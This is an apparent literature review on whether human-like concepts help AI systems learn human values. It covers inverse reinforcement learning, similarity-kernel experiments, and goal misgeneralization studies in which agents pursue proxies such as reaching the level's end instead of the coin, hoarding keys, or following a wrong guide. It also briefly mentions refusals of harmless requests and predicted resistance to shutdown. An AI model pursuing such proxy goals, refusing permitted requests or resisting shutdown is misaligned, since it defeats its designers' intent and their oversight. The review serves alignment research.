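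These are old models, and newer ones may use color more as people do. A smaller comparison in the same study is more troubling for the carry-over inference. Similarities inferred from Qwen2-VL's choices correlated with people's at 0.70. Similarities computed from the features in its visual part correlated with people's at only 0.42, and with those inferred from the model's own choices at 0.38. The language part presumably accounts for much of the difference. So a model's answers can agree with people considerably more than its visual features do.

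Comparisons with brains are also mixed. Du and colleagues found that the models' dimensions matched activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared neural activity with networks trial by trial. The visual areas of two monkeys were highly consistent with each other, but the networks diverged from both. Networks and brains can share overall patterns and still differ on many individual pictures.

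### New words and abstract rules

Networks can learn to generalize simple nouns from surprisingly little data. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes a network that learned only from video recorded by a camera on the head of one child aged 6 to 25 months, and from what people said to the child. It learned which words went with which objects and applied the words to objects it hadn't seen.

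Learning some categories seems to take more than good eyesight and examples. Wang describes an experiment in which Han Zhang and colleagues trained three monkeys on more than ten rules over about 315,000 trials. The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things and to apply the rule to kinds of object they hadn't been trained on. But they failed to extend a rule separating Eastern from Western cultural objects, a task people did well. They were outsiders in something like McDowell's sense, though Wang leaves open whether monkeys with richer experience would succeed. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices most resembled those of networks trained only on images, while people's choices were closer to those of networks that had also learned from language.

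*Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (2026) found that CLIP already matched brain activity in 8-year-olds, while networks trained on images alone matched it robustly only in adults.

Networks also tend to agree less with people as tasks become more abstract. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, had over 200 networks, macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane adults from Bolivia match pictures by meaning, by regularity of shape and by the relations between parts. As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices diverged further from the adults'. The networks' internal similarities still overlapped with those of all the human groups. A second account of the same study, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum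 Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger networks sometimes did better with geometry and relations, but that size could make their grouping by meaning less human.

These networks aren't the strongest AI systems, and older evidence about abstraction is outdated. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) found that people did better on tasks built from abstract rules, while networks did better on tasks with matching statistics but no rule. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argued that modern networks combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly in ways similar to people.

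Language models also match people better on some kinds of meaning than on others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained on text alone did well on properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's better results to its training on images. For learning values, this pattern is better than the reverse, because a model can presumably learn a good deal about cruelty without knowing how things taste. But rating words as people do only tests typical cases, so it doesn't show where a model would apply "cruel" to acts nobody has described before.

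### How far the premise holds

The premise that neural networks have human-like concepts holds for almost any competent image network when it classifies everyday objects in ordinary photographs. For unusual pictures, it holds in part for large networks and those trained on language as well as images, which can match people's accuracy and sometimes their reliance on shape, but not their pattern of mistakes. Image networks reliably agree with people about broad groupings, such as animals and plants, only after training on human judgments. Language models capture much of how people relate word meanings, so they provide the best support for the premise for the concepts that values involve. There is less evidence that they apply those concepts to new cases as people do, which they would need to do for human-like generalization to carry over to goals and values.

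The experiments also weaken the inference's next step, that such agreement must come from inductive biases like ours. Networks do need to share some of our biases, since no finite set of pictures rules out every alternative rule. But ResNet-50 came to prefer shape after training on repainted photographs, and other networks learned from human judgments to group lizards with animals. In both cases, much of the agreement came from training data that ruled out a particular alternative. A network that acquired human-like concepts this way would have human-like goals only if its training had also ruled out the alternative goals.

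## Whether human-like representations make human values easier to learn

Human-like concepts might make the intended goals easier for a system to learn, even if they don't guarantee that it will adopt those goals. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that a machine may often be unable to learn what people value unless it takes account of the concepts those people use.

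Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores outcomes, and an agent learns by trial and error to score well. In the inverse version, an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains a person's choices. Developers can then train an agent on that function. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It describes the largest published application, in which Google Maps inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. But many reward functions can fit the same behavior, just as many rules can fit the same series of numbers.

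### Alice and the bakery

Alice wants coffee and would much rather get it from a small bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, but she doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighborhoods. In two of them, the bakery is in a courtyard like this one, and she goes to the restaurant. In the third, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. At first, the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and expects her to choose her favorite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

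- If the observer takes it for granted that she knows about the unlocked buildings, someone who preferred the bakery would act this way with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002. For someone who preferred the restaurant, the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. The observer ends up only 5% confident that Alice prefers the bakery.
- If the observer gives her a 50% chance of not knowing, the probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.048, because a person who didn't know would go to the restaurant in both courtyard neighborhoods whatever she preferred. The observer is now 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

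Rane and colleagues write the better inference as

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path a person takes, R is the reward function and T̃ is the person's own simplified picture of how the world works, called a construal. The standard method assumes that this picture is correct. The reward an agent can lose through that assumption has an upper limit proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is far higher for agents that plan a long way ahead.

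The test used mazes built from solid blocks, some of which had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so reached the pink goal in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only rewards was confident but wrong that this walker preferred yellow, while a program that inferred rewards and construals together correctly inferred a preference for pink.

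The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly said the walker preferred pink, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% were right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the answers of the program that considered construals and at 0.757 with the other program's.

Those correlations come from only four cases, so they mostly reflect the hard one. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. The program had only two construals to choose between, and the researchers had written both into it.

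The best helper understands a person's concepts and also has better ones of its own. The successful program represented the notches in the maze and allowed for the possibility that the walker didn't know about them. An observer who, like Alice, didn't know the building was unlocked would judge her tastes correctly but couldn't show her the way in.

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues extend the argument to AI alignment in general. They argue that people and machines must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. One of their examples is a young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a wide glass and a tall thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult could both want fair shares and still quarrel over the juice because their concepts of volume differ. But an adult who knows how children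 think about glasses can predict the quarrel and pour the juice into matching glasses, without giving up their own concept of volume.

### What behavior leaves open

Wants and construals are hard to infer together. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both what a person wants and how those wants lead to behavior. Alice's trips fit a taste for pastries combined with ignorance of a door, but they also fit a hatred of pastries combined with a tendency to reliably do the opposite of what she wants. The observer therefore has to make some assumptions about people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between wants and behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

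Yet *Supervised Reward Inference* also cites evidence that people easily allow for one another's mistakes, presumably because we have similar expectations about what people notice, forget and enjoy. Human-like inductive biases would therefore help a machine learn people's values, whether or not it adopted them.

A machine can also ask people what they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes at various distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. In the paper's model, each feature of a path affects the demonstrations only through the product βθ, where θ is how much the person cares about the feature and β is how consistently she attends to it. If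 β is zero, any value of θ fits the demonstrations equally well.

In one study, a robot looked for features that varied a lot between demonstrations, told people which one it was uncertain about, and asked for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In tests with a real robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than without guidance. The robot also used a language model to judge which features people were likely to care about, to avoid wasting their time on irrelevant ones. So it still relied on a fairly human sense of what matters, which the language model had learned from human writing.

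Most of what people value never shows up in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it. Other people can still predict this preference because they know that he values his health and that scorpions endanger it. He proposes that machines infer values from other values in the same way.

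His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose she thinks the shot cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 8%, and that catching flu is worth −100 to her. The shot is worth 12, because it raises her expected outcome from −20 to −8. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the shot is worth nothing to her. A machine that mistook vaccination for one of her ultimate goals would keep arranging shots for her. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce severe misalignment. A system can therefore have all of Miriam's concepts and still extend her values wrongly because it misunderstands why she values something.

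### Extending ratings by similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested the more direct idea that a learner will extend human values better if it judges similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or taking a break to stretch while working from home, adapted from a set of examples about justice. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were and collected more than 20 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, such as morality, honesty and difficulty, with 20 people assigned to each quality.

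The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models for every pair. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between a model's scores and people's. No model was especially human-like on this measure. The correlations ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, and GPT-4 had the highest.

Each model's table of similarities then served as the kernel of a simple learning agent. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity between any two items. The agent couldn't change the kernel, but used it to estimate the rating of one action from the ratings of others. In the learning phase, the agent saw only 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten of them and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning. The researchers counted a choice as bad if people had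 rated the action below 50.

A formula for the simplest case, with two rated actions and one new one, shows why similarity should matter. If the two rated actions are equally similar to the new one, the agent predicts

ŷ = c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (1 + c_p)

where y₀ and y₁ are the known ratings, c_g is the similarity of the new action to each rated one, and c_p is the similarity of the rated actions to each other. Dividing by 1 + c_p stops the agent from counting the same evidence twice. If the rated actions are identical, c_p is 1 and together they count as one.

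Suppose c_p is 0.5 and an agent has learned to rate both stealing from a shop and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. It must now rate demanding a car from an orphanage. If it represents this action as people might, with c_g at 0.75, it predicts 0.75 × (−2) / 1.5 = −1.0. If it represents orphanages and taxis as having little in common, with c_g at 0.3, it predicts −0.4. The training and reward are the same in both cases, but in the second the agent rates the new action as only mildly bad and may choose it if it rates the alternatives lower.

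Misjudging how similar the rated actions are to each other affects the prediction less. If the agent has c_g right but sets c_p at 0.95, also an error of 0.45, it predicts about −0.77. The experimental results support this. For morality, reward on unseen actions correlated more strongly with how human-like a model's similarities were between learned and unseen actions (0.77) than with how human-like they were among the learned actions alone (0.497).

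The table shows how reward and bad choices correlate with representational alignment over all 50 actions. If human-like similarities help, the correlation should be positive for reward and negative for bad choices.

| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on unseen actions | Bad choices on unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.631 | −0.691 |
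| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.610 | −0.506 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.095 | 0.598 | −0.561 |
| Social status | 0.131 | −0.188 | 0.550 | −0.662 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.132 | 0.533 | −0.564 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | −0.204 | 0.453 | −0.577 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | −0.122 | 0.405 | −0.293 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | −0.180 | 0.353 | −0.340 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | −0.151 | 0.225 | −0.222 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.174 | −0.241 | 0.222 |

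On unseen actions, results matched the prediction for nine of the ten qualities. But during the learning phase, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices for morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these choices were actions rated just under 50, and that the same agents made far fewer of the really bad choices.

Difficulty is the exception. The researchers report no significant effect on unseen actions, and the correlations run opposite to the expected direction. They suspect that what people find difficult depends too much on the individual. Another possibility is that people who compare stealing with refusing to pay a taxi driver are already thinking about how wrong each one is. Their similarity judgments would then partly be moral judgments, which would help with morality and loyalty but not with difficulty.

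The sample is also small, at 20 models. If each model counts once, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and six of the ten correlations with reward on unseen actions do. The researchers report much stronger significance for nearly all of them, presumably because they counted repeated runs of the same model separately.

As a control, the researchers replaced the human ratings with a meaningless reward, the number of characters in each description, and built a kernel that treated descriptions of similar length as similar. During learning, an agent with this length kernel averaged 80 on the length reward, while an agent with the human kernel averaged 70. With morality as the reward, the human kernel averaged 80 and the length kernel 44. So human-like similarities aren't better for every task. On unseen actions, however, the control didn't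 work as intended. The human kernel scored 48 on the length reward and the length kernel 44, which the researchers attribute to an unlucky split of the actions in a few runs.

### What the agents had no chance to get wrong

In this experiment, both assumptions behind the carry-over inference hold by design. The agent can extend its ratings only through its table of similarities, so its concepts must shape its preferences. Its reward is the human rating itself, rather than something that merely correlates with what people value.

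The experiment is therefore good evidence that human values are easier to learn from human-like representations, but it doesn't test whether a trained agent would adopt those values over a proxy that is just as easy to represent. The list of actions contains a plausible proxy, since 23 of the 50 descriptions begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and most of those sound unreasonable. An agent might learn to avoid demands and refusals instead of unfairness. It would then do well on most of the list but wrongly avoid demanding that a groundskeeper look after a playground. Having human concepts wouldn't prevent this, because people also have the concept of a demand.

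The control experiment supports the same point. The agent that averaged 70 on text length used people's own similarity judgments. It learned to favor long descriptions, at least among the actions it had tried, because the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models play the game directly, choosing each action after reading the earlier actions and rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between representational alignment and reward fell to 0.1. Companies had already trained these models to behave well, which made the game too easy to show much about the effect of their representations.

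### Similarity inside language models

Later studies test whether anything like the kernel operates inside a language model, where nobody has fixed the similarities in advance. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that it does. After a model was fine-tuned on moral judgments, the more similar its internal representations of a new case and a training case were, the more likely it was to give the new case the training case's verdict, with correlations above 0.9. The similarity measure also included how likely the model was to reproduce the training case's verdict, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

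If models extend verdicts by similarity, their mistakes should appear where their measure of similarity differs from ours. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found such mistakes by taking 30 moral scenarios on which models closely matched people and changing a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models rated the two campaigns about the same. In terms of the formula, their c_g was too high for two sentences with similar wording but nearly opposite meanings. Newer models may well recognize this difference, but the method is still useful because agreement on the original scenarios had not revealed the problem.

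In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined 23 models and found that their representations reflected human moral categories only weakly. In 18 of them, the representations of typical acts of care and harm overlapped instead of pointing in opposite directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that simple methods can read moral categories from a model's internal activity, but adds that these representations can be brittle and biased.

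Li and colleagues then ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the weak form of the carry-over inference. They trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgments. One method rewarded right answers, which soon raised accuracy on moral questions to between 69% and 78% but left the models' internal similarities almost unchanged. The other adjusted only those similarities. Their agreement with human similarities rose from about 0.05 to at least 0.24, but accuracy on moral questions improved only slightly.

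The models with more human-like similarities nevertheless became harder to trick into helping with harmful requests, while those that had learned the right answers became easier to trick. This is better evidence than Wynn and colleagues' correlations, because the researchers changed the representations and behavior changed with them. But a control with shuffled judgments produced part of the improvement, so not all of it came from the human content. Three of the four models also began to refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that some of the gain came from general caution. And since the similarities came from moral judgments, the result doesn't show that more human-like concepts of non-moral things, such as lizards, would make a model safer.

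Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how training a model on one value affects its support for others. They used 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. They fine-tuned four models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured the effect on all 66 in situations where two values conflicted. The score was the share of the remaining gap to 100% support that training closed. If training on patience raised a model's support for honesty from 60% of cases to 80%, for example, the score was 0.5.

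The similarity between written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal representations of acting on the two values predicted them much better (0.45, where the best possible score was about 0.89). Which values a model represents as similar therefore seems to influence how it extends them. These similarities were also largely the same across models (average correlation 0.84), as one would expect if the models had learned the same structure from human writing.

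But the researchers didn't ask people which values belong together, so the low score for written descriptions doesn't show that human judgments would also score low. The models' shared structure may differ from ours in ways that matter. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a side effect that most people who want a sympathetic listener don't want.

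## What agents pursue when their skills survive and the situation changes

Wynn and colleagues rewarded their learners with human ratings, so the learners had little chance to learn a different goal. Other researchers instead train an agent in a simple game where a proxy earns as much reward as the intended goal, then change the game to see which of the two the agent pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

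*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; earlier version posted in 2021) reported the first experiments of this kind. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play from the screen pixels. A program generated 100,000 levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. But in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

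The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they trained agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the agents missed far fewer coins, and raising that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

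The agent clearly detected walls, gaps and enemies, but it may not have detected the coin in any useful sense. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the original agent earned almost the same reward, which suggests that it had only been bumping into coins on its way. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed slightly fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see them would have. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, while another part, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, but it showed no discernible difference when a coin was visible.

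The CoinRun agent may never have learned to tell coins from scenery, because it never needed to. So CoinRun isn't a clean real-life version of the example in which two agents share a perfect concept of a coin but only one seeks coins.

The researchers also tried levels where the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so an agent acting on those estimates would have stopped there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, but the actor had learned to move right. This is a problem for Millidge's hope that good judges of human values will produce good agents because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

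Nobody has tested people who were trained in the same way, so any comparison with them is a guess. Someone who had played other video games would probably assume that the coin mattered, because coins usually do. Someone who had never seen a video game, and had only the score as a guide, might well conclude that the aim was to finish the level. The experienced player's advantage would come from knowing what coins are for in games, which the network had no information about when it started.

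### Cheese, keys and a yellow line

In another game, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and afterwards the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A person could easily have learned the same thing. More surprisingly, the mouse still relied on location when the cheese had appeared in various places near the corner during training, unless those places covered quite a large area. So an agent can learn a proxy even when the intended goal fits its training somewhat better.

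The game of keys and chests is better evidence that an agent can recognize the relevant objects and still pursue the wrong one. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

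This agent could detect and use both keys and chests. It had learned to collect keys for their own sake, much as a machine might keep arranging flu shots for Miriam after the shots stopped working. A person would probably have noticed that only chests earned points, though people sometimes pile up money they will never spend.

The third game separated color from shape. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward had never distinguished color from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that standard, and a person could have made either one. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

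In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why this agent chose a yellow gem over a red line by training more than 1,000 agents. They found that shrinking the agent's picture had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

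The explanation seems to be that the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid would also find a green line there, while one that relied on the red grid would go for the yellow gem. Agents whose training differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and training levels came to rely on different grids. This accounted for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color over shape.

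"It prefers yellow things" therefore used our concepts to describe the behavior of an agent that used quite different ones. The case is weaker evidence against the carry-over inference because the agent's grouping of colors wasn't human-like to begin with. The experiment also shows that testing a single agent reveals little. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

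### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would apply to any learning system, including ones trained without rewards. Theirs has three parts:

- A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can quickly adjust it to do the task well there, compared with training a new system from scratch.
- Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* in that setting if it already does well at the corresponding task without any adjustment.
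- *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

The definition requires that the system be able to do what its designers wanted, so a system that simply breaks down doesn't count. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire.

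Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. It moves around a three-dimensional world and earns rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game. In training, a partner often showed it the right order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent still followed it and kept collecting penalties, scoring far worse than if it had moved at random. By contrast, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability.

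The agent tracked its partner accurately and got past the obstacles. It also received its past rewards as part of its input, so in principle it could have discovered the mistake. A person whose guide had always been right might still trust her after one penalty, but most people would stop following her as their score kept falling, because they would remember that they had only followed her to earn points.

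The other example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues, in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the values of the unknowns. Each sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one unknown or three. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" After the user told it that 6 was 6, it answered 8.

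Gopher behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering. The sample dialogues fit that rule, but the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once Gopher knew the values of all the variables. Hardly anyone would have drawn that conclusion, because people know what asking a question is for. Newer models would presumably do better, but the mistake is useful because Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, so lack of skill doesn't explain it.

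In a simpler game, the designers' reward contained the information the agent needed. The agent earned points for eating apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had earned points for apples and never for shields. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

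People would probably do better than these agents with the keys, the bad guide, the sum and the shields, because in each case they would understand that one thing was a means to another and would drop the means when it stopped working. Better eyesight or more human-like categories wouldn't explain the difference. People's concepts would help them much less with the corner of the maze and the yellow line, because the training left the goal ambiguous.

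### What attracts an agent to an object

These experiments each show that an agent can pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal, but they don't let us predict when it will. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which new objects an agent would pursue from its training history. They used small mazes containing a single goal object, which was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring. They trained one agent on each of these 12 goals, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 108 agents for the main analysis, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

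The tests offered each agent a choice between two objects. The researchers used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new color, green, and two new shapes. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in the training told the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. If A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

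P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object with a lead of 400 points should therefore win about 91% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, because it includes others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices were fairly consistent even among objects they had never seen.

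Shape usually mattered more to the agents than color. They were most attracted to crosses and least attracted to black, the color of the maze walls. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to other diamonds, even though color and shape had predicted the reward equally well in both cases.

Agents trained in two stages also kept much of what they learned in the first. One that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that trained on red diamonds before red crosses valued crosses much less than one that trained only on red crosses.

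### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It doesn't simulate the network, which has 4.8 million weights. Instead, it represents each agent by ten numbers, one for each color and shape in the experiment, and simulates how training would change them if the agent were learning to value its goal. The model works roughly like this:

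1. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape.
2. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to go for it.
3. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level, and then stops.
4. Features that stand out to the network gain value faster, and training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another.

For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, the value of some other object h comes out as

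v(h) = v(g) · s(h, g) / s(g, g)

where s(h, g) measures how similar the network treats the two objects as being. To compute it, one adds up a similarity score for every pairing of a feature of h with a feature of g. In the fitted model, the score of a feature with itself is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The trained goal's own value, v(g), is about 1.43.

After training on red crosses, these numbers give a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red plus sign 0.42, so the agent should go for the cross. After training on red diamonds, a blue diamond is worth 0.60 and a red plus sign 1.04, so it should go for the red object. This is partly because the network treats plus signs and diamonds as somewhat alike. (The fitted model actually starts with a slight bias against every object, which lowers all four values but leaves both choices the same.)

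The model also explains the effects of earlier training. Training on red crosses doesn't directly reduce the value of blue or of diamonds, so they mostly keep the value they had. But if an agent has already trained on red diamonds, a red cross starts out with some value because it is red. Training then adds less value before the red cross reaches the fixed level, so the cross shape gains less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A dog that has learned that a bell means food will learn little about a light that later comes on with the bell.

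Brown and Young measured the average difference between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.368 and their model scored 0.151, while the best possible score for any method that gives each object a single value was 0.092. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, so order mattered much less overall than the idea of early, lasting values might suggest. Brown and Young also fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages reasonably well.

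This is good evidence that what stands out to a network shapes what it will pursue. It supports the carry-over inference's assumption that the same inductive biases affect both concepts and goals. But human-like biases won't necessarily produce the intended goals. The agents were fairly human-like in favoring shape, since people also tend to name objects by shape, unlike the image classifiers that relied on texture. Such an agent, trained to pick ripe tomatoes, might pick green ones because of its preference for shape. A human helper would notice the shape just as readily, but would choose by color because she knew the point was to get ripe tomatoes.

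The results on earlier training also bear on Carlsmith's and Wheaton's arguments from the order in which language models learn. Those arguments concern early concepts, but Brown and Young found that early *values* persist, so later training may add a goal without removing the old one. That is reassuring if the early values are good, but it would make bad ones harder to train away. Brown and Young's agents were small networks of one design, though, and they trained each with only one random seed. Because the choice of seed made a large difference to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the result for any single agent is weak evidence.

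### Whether these agents have goals at all

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and testing. Researchers could observe only what the systems did, so they couldn't show that any of them had learned a goal. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, conceded this in an interview for the review and suggested that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

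The CoinRun agent fits that description rather well. It ran through the wall and kept going right, which looks more like a habit than an attempt to get anywhere. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for distinguishing the two, which compares how probable a path would be if the system were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the system were a "device", reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and only about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a familiar route. But the researchers had generated these paths to imitate the different kinds of failure, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the trained CoinRun agent was pursuing a goal.

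Brown and Young's scores provide better evidence. If their agents had only memorized reactions to particular pictures, one score per object probably would not have predicted which object they chose from each new pair. But by this standard, a moth that flew towards brighter lamps would also have consistent preferences.

Hadshar mentions the reply that it may not matter whether a system's internal workings fit the description of having a goal. If a sufficiently capable system acts as though it has the wrong goal, people will have to deal with the results either way. That seems right about the harm such a system could do. But Soares's prediction that capable systems will resist shutdown depends on their planning ahead, so an agent with a habit of moving right does not support it.

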